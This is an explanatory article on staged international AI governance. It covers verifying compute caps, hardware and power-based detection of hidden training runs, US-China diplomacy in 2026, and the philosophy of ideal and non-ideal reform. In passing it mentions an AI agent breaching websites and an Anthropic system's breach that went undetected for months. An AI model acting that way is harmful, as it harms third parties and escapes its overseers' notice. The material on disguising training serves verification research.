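# Staged transition to AI governance regimes that cannot yet be verified

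## What does a staged transition to AI governance mean?

A staged transition to AI governance is a plan that starts with weak, temporary rules on advanced artificial intelligence and moves to strict ones later, because nobody can yet check or enforce the strict rules. Such plans became more common in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems grew more capable and the heads of some leading companies began to ask for slower progress. Most of the plans would eventually need institutions that do not exist, such as inspectors whom both the United States and China would admit to their data centres. The subject draws on arms control, political philosophy and computer engineering.

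### A cap that neither side can check

Suppose two rival states each fear what the other might build. Each would accept a limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model, provided the other side kept to it too, but neither can tell whether the other is complying. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its machines are computing, and neither government wants the other's engineers inside its facilities. Both states may therefore refuse a deal they would like to have.

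Two governments could move in steps toward a binding cap on the size of AI projects. For the first two years, they tell each other about their largest projects, set up a telephone line for accidents, and ask their own companies to stay below the limit. Meanwhile, engineers from both countries work on a way to measure a project's size without exposing its secrets. When the method has worked at a few test sites, the governments sign the binding cap and let inspectors in.

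The binding cap with its inspectors is the *end-state regime*, the rules and institutions that a series of reforms aims at and that its proposers judge best or at least good enough. The first two years are a *stage*, a period with its own rules, its own means of checking compliance and a condition for moving on. Success at the test sites is the *entry condition* of the next stage, what must be true before that stage begins. The voluntary ceiling is an *interim restriction*, a limit that its makers impose for the length of a stage and intend to replace or lift.

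The two governments must choose the entry condition carefully, because a fixed date will arrive even if the inspection method doesn't work, while a specified event may never happen. If the event never happens, the temporary ceiling will last for as long as the governments respect it. Someone must also judge whether the test sites succeeded, and each government will want its own people to do so.

### What the rules would govern

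The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *training run* sets those numbers. Computers process an enormous amount of text and other data, compare the model's output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its day. Training runs use *AI chips*, processors that do a great many multiplications and additions at once. The United States limits their sale to China. The most advanced chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, may sell there under licence is the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

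Engineers measure the computation in a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. If the two states set their cap at 10^26 FLOP and each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, while 100,000 chips reach it in less than 12 days. A rival who has counted the chips in a building therefore still does not know whether their owner has broken the cap, because the chips may have spent the whole period answering customers' questions.

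*Superintelligence*, as a technical term, usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Since September 2026 the word has had a confusing second use, because President Trump ordered American agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An American document on "SI" is therefore usually about AI in general. The White House announced that China had agreed to the new term, but according to The Jakarta Post's opinion column *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry "respects" the change and signalled no plan to adopt it.

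*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. It can accelerate progress so much that one stage of a plan contains the advances planners expected over several. It can also weaken a limit measured in FLOP, since better training methods produce more capability from the same amount of computation. Concern about this extends beyond the United States. Mint's *AI race* notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document of September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might escape human control.

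### Compliance and adequacy

People who object that a regime "cannot yet be verified" may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

People who say a regime cannot yet be verified may mean that nobody can check compliance. *Verification* means finding out whether the parties obey a rule, by methods that a distrustful rival would accept. A government that inspects its own laboratories and reports that all is well has not done this, because its rival would not accept the report.

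Or they may mean that nobody can tell whether the rule would do any good if everyone obeyed it, which is a question of *validation*. Even if inspectors could verify perfectly that no run had exceeded the cap of 10^26 FLOP, a dangerous system might still appear, because the cap was too high from the start or because better methods had since made it too high.

Verifying that people follow a rule is different from validating that the rule would work if they did. A worldwide ban on building superintelligence would, if everyone complied, remove the danger of a superintelligent system escaping human control, though it might cause other harms. But the ban lacks a way of knowing that everyone complies. A rule that permits superintelligence once its developer has shown it to be safe has the opposite problem. An inspector can confirm that the developer ran the required tests, but researchers have no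 settled method for determining whether a system that passes them is safe to build. The system may behave differently outside the test, and its examiners may be less capable than it is.

In a staged plan, engineering and diplomacy can in time satisfy an entry condition about verification, such as a working inspection method, but more inspectors cannot satisfy a condition about validation, which concerns whether the rule itself works. A plan that waits only for verification may therefore adopt a rule that is well enforced but protects nobody.

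### Three end states

A halt is the simplest option to describe. States forbid the development of AI beyond some level until somebody has shown that it is safe to continue. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, collected signatures for a *Statement on Superintelligence* that demands a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence, VOA reported. A halt puts validation first, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to resume. It also requires the most verification, because the ban has to cover everyone who owns enough chips. Unless its drafters specify what would count as showing that AI is safe, a halt meant to be temporary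 has no way to end.

Under licensed and monitored development, frontier work continues, but only with permission. A national or international authority licenses each large training run or each release, inspectors monitor the data centres, and a developer whose model fails its tests may not proceed. Civil aviation and nuclear power are regulated in roughly this way, which explains much of the idea's appeal. Developers still compete and still have a motive to cheat. A licence is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, so the tests need to be validated again for each new model.

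A joint international project would pool frontier work in one laboratory controlled jointly by its member states, which would forbid such work elsewhere. Advocates often compare it to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Verification is easier inside the laboratory, because each member's own scientists work there and can see what is being done. Outside it, members must still make sure that nobody is running a second project in secret, as they would under a halt. They also have to agree early on who controls the results. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI would hold a great deal of power, and its smaller members might come to fear it as much as they had feared the race.

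These end states can follow one another. Some people want a halt as an interim restriction, to allow time to set up a licensing authority or a joint laboratory. Others would be content to keep the halt in place.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No government or international body runs any of the three. Existing AI governance consists of forums for discussion, promises by companies, and a few binding laws, including those of the European Union, California and South Korea.

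The United States and China held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what each side would notify the other of (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

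In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said what the channel still needs. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected one likely trigger to be an AI agent, a system that acts on computers by itself, breaking into websites in the other country. Companies can only report incidents that someone notices, and according to the Jakarta Post's columnist, one breach by an Anthropic system in January 2026 went undetected until August.

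Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's programme in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the alert channel and warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The agreement sets a limit of a sort, but compliance cannot currently be checked. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted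 that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a looser version, in which Xi spoke of working together so that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. Another summit was expected at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. So far, these arrangements let each government learn only what the other chooses to tell it, and neither has the right to check for itself. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council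 official also quoted by VOA, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he saw some use in the talks for building confidence.

Within the United States, the federal government relies on companies' consent. Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, commits agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector". It provides for a month of government access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Federal testers may learn a good deal in a month, but outsiders could not judge this because the government had not published the voluntary framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*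 (2026) asked for its release on 9 September.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The signatories promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an account in a partisan outlet, quotes the accord at length, including the audit clause, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as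 intended". The clause covers whether a company follows its own procedures, but not validation, which is whether those procedures are good enough to prevent harm.

The audit also would not amount to verification that a rival state would accept. Business Standard noted that the accord contains no common auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories did allow that it "may make sense" one day to turn the steps into law. The accord therefore looks like a first stage, but it sets no entry condition for the next, since the text gives no date or event that would bring the law about.

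Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had compulsory powers to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that bind providers of general-purpose models. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These powers let the Commission check things that no other body discussed here can, but only for models placed on the European market. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore has no authority over a government laboratory in the United States or China that never sells its model in Europe.

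The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of existing research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a regular place to meet. Neither body can inspect anything, and the panel's remit excludes military uses. If the panel helps a staged transition, it will help with validation, by establishing what scientists do and do not know about whether safeguards work. China has meanwhile promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which, in the words of the Jakarta Post column, "binds no one".

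### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed what has come to be known as *pacing*, which means deliberately setting how fast frontier capabilities advance rather than halting them. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he wanted independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among leading developers and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but the two governments did not.

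Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said America must beat China, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported. Later diplomacy has not changed either position. The dialogue that Bessent described in November includes no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews staff noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had already ruled out any drift of the talks "toward global governance". On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong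 that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), which retells a South China Morning Post report.

The two states in the opening example would sign a cap if they could check compliance. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said that it would, and even a perfect inspection method would not by itself get them to sign.

The first stage of a transition may not need an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If these estimates are right, the United States could limit the computing power of its own companies and lose only part of its lead. An American regulator could also check those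 companies without a rival's permission. The argument depends on estimates that are hard to test, and on China remaining short of chips.

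## What can be verified about AI development today, and what cannot?

An American regulator trying to slow American companies and a foreign inspector confirming the slowdown would both need something to inspect. The three main inputs to AI development are computing power, data, and algorithms (the methods engineers use to turn the first two into a model). Data and algorithms are information that people can copy and carry away, while computing power comes from machines that fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Partly for that reason, the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board recommended checking computing power in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The Board also pointed out that nobody can build frontier AI without computing power, and that the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

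Rules are easier to check the closer they stay to the machines. Seven of them, in rough order of difficulty:

| Rule | What someone would observe | Who would look | State of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare every large data centre | Buildings, cooling plant, power supply | Intelligence services, analysts with satellite images | Exist for large sites |
| Declare every AI chip | Racks of chips, manufacturers' sales records | Inspectors on site | Exist if a state admits inspectors; older chips remain a gap |
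| Keep each declared training run below a cap | Records of use, set against the chips' capacity | Inspectors, with a data centre that both sides trust | Need engineering |
| Do no training on chips reserved for serving customers | Electric current, power, network traffic | The inspectors' own sensors | Work on single chips; need engineering at scale |
| Train only with permitted data and methods, and pass set tests | Data, code and the finished model | Software that both sides have examined | Need engineering; the tests themselves lack settled science |
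| Do no large training on small or scattered sites | Very little from outside | Chip registries, informants | Face a barrier, which chip tracking can shrink |
| Do no research on certain algorithms | Staff, their messages, their experiments | Inspectors inside laboratories, whistleblowers | Face a barrier where the research needs few chips |

### Buildings and chips

A data centre turns its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes the heat makes the building recognisable from above. A state can look for these buildings by satellite without anyone's permission. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They may miss smaller sites.

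A site barely large enough for satellites to find reliably could break the 10^26 FLOP cap from the earlier example in about four months. Satellite images are good evidence about a state's largest projects, but they are not enough on their own to enforce a cap of that size.

Counting chips needs more cooperation but no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought inspectors could start at once if states let them in. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, in which a chip responds to signals from servers at known places and the delay shows roughly where it is. This would spare states the visits, but it depends on a secret key inside each chip,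 and today's chips do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every new AI chip before it was sold. For chips already sold, Koopmanschap and Barten draw on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

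Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also be unknown. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites that hold 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch looked only for large, visible facilities, and an intelligence service could surely find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, more than enough for a run above the cap.

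### How a check on declared computing works

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check whether the owners' account of how they use them is consistent. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, with the same speed per chip and the same cap of 10^26 FLOP.

The inspectors start by counting the chips, comparing the count with the manufacturers' sales records, and installing cameras. They use the count to calculate the building's computing capacity. In 90 days, 20,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the cap allows for a single run.

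The company keeps an hourly register of what its chips did. To prevent later rewriting, it gives the inspectors a *hash* of each entry when the entry is made. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but any later change to the data produces a different hash. The inspectors therefore have proof of what the company wrote down without having read it.

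The inspectors then add up the work in the register and subtract it from the capacity. If the register explains 95 per cent of the chips' time, the unexplained remainder is about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, or 8 per cent of the cap, and the company can argue that no forbidden run could fit inside it. Scher and Thiergart call this *compute accounting*. But thirteen buildings with the same remainder would together leave room for a whole run, and a single building would accumulate as much in a little over three years. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across a country and over a long time, and somebody has to decide in advance how large a total is tolerable. The doubt about compliance that remains after all the agreed checks, and that the parties must accept, is called the *residual uncertainty*.

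A register can be consistent and still be false, so the inspectors also pick entries at random and ask the company for the data behind them. A data centre that both sides trust then reruns the work and compares the results. The inspectors need few samples. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false and they test *k* entries, they catch at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 tests have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the register, however many entries it has. The main difficulty is getting a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Rerunning the work is also complicated because AI computations do not always give exactly the same output twice.

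When the count, the register and the samples disagree, the inspectors ask to visit. This last step is called a *challenge inspection*, and the earlier steps are much less effective if a state can refuse it without consequences. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, describes how this might work between the United States and China. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with the chip inventories and, if they did not match, request "managed access", a visit whose limits the host helps to set. The governments would have agreed beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one.

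Parts of the verification procedure already exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". He rated cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips for how long, as currently deployable. However, each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out organisations that own their chips. Ansari also found that the European Union, Britain and the United States under its former reporting rules had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them.

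### Training or ordinary use

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, which is called *inference*. A rule might reserve certain data centres for inference, and inspectors would then have to distinguish it from training without reading the operator's software, which the operator could alter. They could do this by measuring the chips' electric current. Training includes a step, absent from inference, that adjusts the model's numbers. The speed of this step depends mainly on memory, so the chip's current drops briefly, and the dip is hard to mistake.

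Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier fitted to these recordings distinguished the three categories with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in the recordings it was fitted to. They then disguised training in four ways, as a dishonest operator might, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the other three. It detected training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 per cent of the time for the fourth. An extra rule written for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to 98 per cent or more, but the method's weak point is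 still disguises that nobody has anticipated.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was trained only on permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In another H200 test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. All 188 used the same kind of disguise, and the model was very small by current standards. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When that recording was incomplete, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during innocent activity, which at least alerts the inspector to a problem. When the recording was contaminated with training, the monitor could silently miss hidden training.

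A rate estimated from one false alarm is very uncertain. If it held, though, a building with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors could not simply put a probe on every chip and investigate every alarm.

Metering a whole data centre's power use could be a simple way to detect large training runs. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations of this pattern and of a detector that follows it as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only one of eight ways of hiding training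 worked. Its strongest version concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, hiding training also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a computer model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. Still, the evidence has improved quickly. In April 2026 Samar Ansari could find no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. By late November there were figures, though only for one chip and one simulation.

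### What a run contains

A government may care less about the size of a training run than about what went into it, for example whether the developer used forbidden data or skipped a required safety test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, splits checking such rules into two tasks. Inspectors must first confirm that a model came from the data and code its developer declared, and then that the model has the properties the rule requires.

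For the first task, engineers have designs and a few components. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them, which a separate secure facility would examine. The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, provided that guards make sure there is no other exit, but it would not prevent the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

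The second task is only partly an engineering problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that security features in recent chips could be used to prove that the model under test is the one the developer uses. But they caution that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, and that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties even when the security works. Baker and colleagues add that validation is a separate task, since confirming a model's score on a test for dangerous knowledge does not show that limiting the score makes anyone safer.

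### Small and scattered computing

The methods described so far assume that inspectors know where the computing happens. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of a verification regime would fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous system fell, which tends to happen as algorithms improve. They distinguish monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips, and searching for hidden capacity. They expect the first two to remain workable at lower thresholds, though more expensive. They expect the search to fail because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, more ordinary buildings have to be ruled out, and fewer people work there who might talk.

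Developers can also divide one training run among several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors might have to watch even relatively small sites under a ban on large runs. Baker and colleagues restrict their paper to projects that use thousands of chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, instead makes the worst-case assumption that scattered training would work almost as well as training in one place.

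No sensor removes this difficulty, but a regime may have to face it only once. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors register every new chip at the factory, hidden sites can hold only chips that were in circulation before the agreement began. Those chips wear out and become outdated. A state that started registering chips years before signing an agreement would therefore leave fewer unregistered chips to search for later, and it could start without a treaty. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether large numbers of ordinary processors could serve instead.

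### Research on algorithms

Satellites and power meters cannot detect a better training method, which can begin as an idea and spread as a page of notes. Those who want to limit such research therefore have to watch people. Baker and colleagues list three ways to do this: whistleblower protection programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. All three exist and need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know of a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they can lie.

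*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a bolder proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could question employees and read staff messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes. According to the commentary, these inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules, including limits on recursive self-improvement. They would check whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into more capable models, and cap how long AI systems could work unsupervised.

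If that is right, "cannot be verified" often means only that no state will accept what verification would require. The claim seems right for research that needs large experiments, since these run on chips and leave logs. It is less convincing for work that needs little computing and for laboratories that their governments have not declared. To rule out undeclared laboratories, the commentary relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the gaps already described.

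### Access and secrets

Few governments would let a rival read the internal messages of their most valuable companies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this reluctance central to their explanation of why arms control is so rare, and the War on the Rocks article applies that explanation to AI. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can show it where the adversary would be vulnerable in a later crisis or war.

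An agreement is possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side is no more than the inspected side can grant without endangering itself. Since each state both inspects and submits to inspection, this condition must hold in both directions. Two rivals may therefore sincerely want the same limit and still find no level of access that suits both.

The gap between *A* and *S* depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything else, so a state can watch them from space. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. The War on the Rocks article takes these examples from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, and places AI data centres somewhere between the two. Data centres are easy to spot, but a single one may serve chatbot customers, a laboratory and an intelligence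 agency. An inspector who wanted only to confirm the size of a training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.

A check can reveal whether a party has complied without revealing anything else. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a human inspector remembers what he sees, whereas both sides can read a computer program line by line to confirm that it retains nothing. In a demonstration he describes, the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic examined a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without any party revealing its data to the others.

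Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that two rival states would both guard. The operator's machines would issue hashes of their data during normal work, and the operator would later bring the data to the neutral site. A computer there would check the data against the hashes, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results. This would also keep the tests secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons contains such knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions beforehand could train the model to pass. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that applies the same principle to cables, giving the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors so that it can see they receive only hashes. There is some interest in such checks in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing,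 Dong discusses independent checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets, but warns that no verification will take the politics out of the technology.

It is doubtful that any of this would hold against a state. Harack himself thinks the security features in today's commercial chips are probably sufficient for commercial secrets, but he would not rely on them against a serious attempt by the United States or China. Samar Ansari argues that hardware need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it. That standard suits the inspecting side, which wants to know of any interference, but is less reassuring to the inspected side, whose secrets are gone by the time anyone finds the broken seal.

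Even a check that works perfectly may reveal more than intended. The War on the Rocks article points out that a long series of harmless reports could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, especially to a rival who combined them with satellite images and hiring data or stored them until better analysis tools became available. The article calls the property that a check would need "filterability", and regards its feasibility against a state as conjecture.

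The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that inspections would expose laboratories' secrets, rather than trying to prevent it. Laboratories already leak through staff who change jobs, spies and hacking, so it argues that foreign inspectors would learn little that their governments could not steal. This argument is somewhat persuasive for company secrets, but it does not cover the intelligence and military work in the same buildings, which governments guard more closely and would be least willing to open to inspectors.

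### How long the missing tools would take

Estimates of what can be verified differ mainly because researchers assume different amounts of access. Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify five types of agreement, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project with pooled resources, such as a joint laboratory, and, with some political reservations, the sharing of knowledge or chips. They could not verify rules on computation in data centres in 2025 but would be able to after the five years, though elsewhere the report gives the time needed as "a few years". The rating for joint detection of AI emergencies rose from "no" to "maybe". The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited", so the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about human involvement in military operations would probably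 be hard to verify.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three rely on people, and the other three are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress, and they give no date for that.

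Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Most of the methods in their survey still need years of research, but they say engineers could probably design and test one device, a secure processor fitted next to existing chips, in less than two years. Samar Ansari gives a longer timeline for meters built into the chips themselves. Citing earlier work, Ansari estimates 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that the dominance of a few chip manufacturers, on which the whole approach depends, may not last much longer than the work would take.

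Verification of AI development has begun to attract money and attention. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to support the development of tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, reports that the firm is building a pilot that repeats declared computations on a rack of H200 chips. Its partner in that account, the start-up Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, with a commitment to publish the failures. Neither company had results to report at that point, and neither mentioned a rival state taking part.

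## Does a path of reform need an agreed ideal at its end?

Some of the tools for checking compliance with a strict limit on AI may not exist before the 2030s, and the people who want such a limit disagree about what should follow it. Some want a lasting halt, some want licensed development, and others want one joint laboratory. Reformers may never begin if they must settle that disagreement first, but if they start without settling it, they need another way to tell a good first step from a bad one.

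Political philosophers have argued over a similar problem since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. *Ideal theory* describes a perfectly just society, usually one in which everyone accepts and follows the rules. *Non-ideal theory* is about what to do when just institutions are absent or some people will not comply. Much of the philosophers' disagreement is about how to choose steps when the best arrangement is distant and hard to see, and that part of the debate applies to AI governance.

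### The case for a destination

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls said the task of non-ideal theory is to work out how people might reach a long-term goal, usually by gradual steps. He required these steps to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. He thought the goal had to come first because nobody can judge whether a step is effective without knowing what it should bring about.

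The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the most developed defence of this view in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argues that a reform's merit depends on its place on the path as well as on what it improves today. A reform that removes one injustice can therefore be a mistake if it would "permanently block" progress toward overall justice. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) quotes this phrase from Simmons.

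Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to exchange reports on their largest training runs, and each government writes its own. This is better than no exchange, because it may prevent some misunderstandings. But each government then has an office that depends on self-reporting and officials who are used to it. When engineers later offer a device that would let a rival check the figures, both governments can reply that they already have a system. If the final regime needs inspectors, the reports may have made it harder to reach, and someone who looked only at the first year would not have seen this.

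Rawls and Simmons claim that reformers have to weigh relieving present injustice against progress toward the goal, and that they cannot do so without knowing the goal. Both accept that it is sometimes wrong to leave people in an unjust situation because relieving it would delay something better.

### Ranking without a best option

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare two options without knowing which option is best. We can tell that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. In the same way, we can tell that a working channel for reporting AI accidents is better than none without knowing whether a halt would be the best regime.

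Sen added that knowing the best option would not rank the others, because they can fall short of it in different respects. Take a monitored cap on training runs as the ideal. One country has a cap and no monitors, and another has monitors and no cap. Each lacks one of the two features, and the description of the ideal does not tell us which country is closer to it. (Whether limits should come before the means to check them is a hard question in its own right.)

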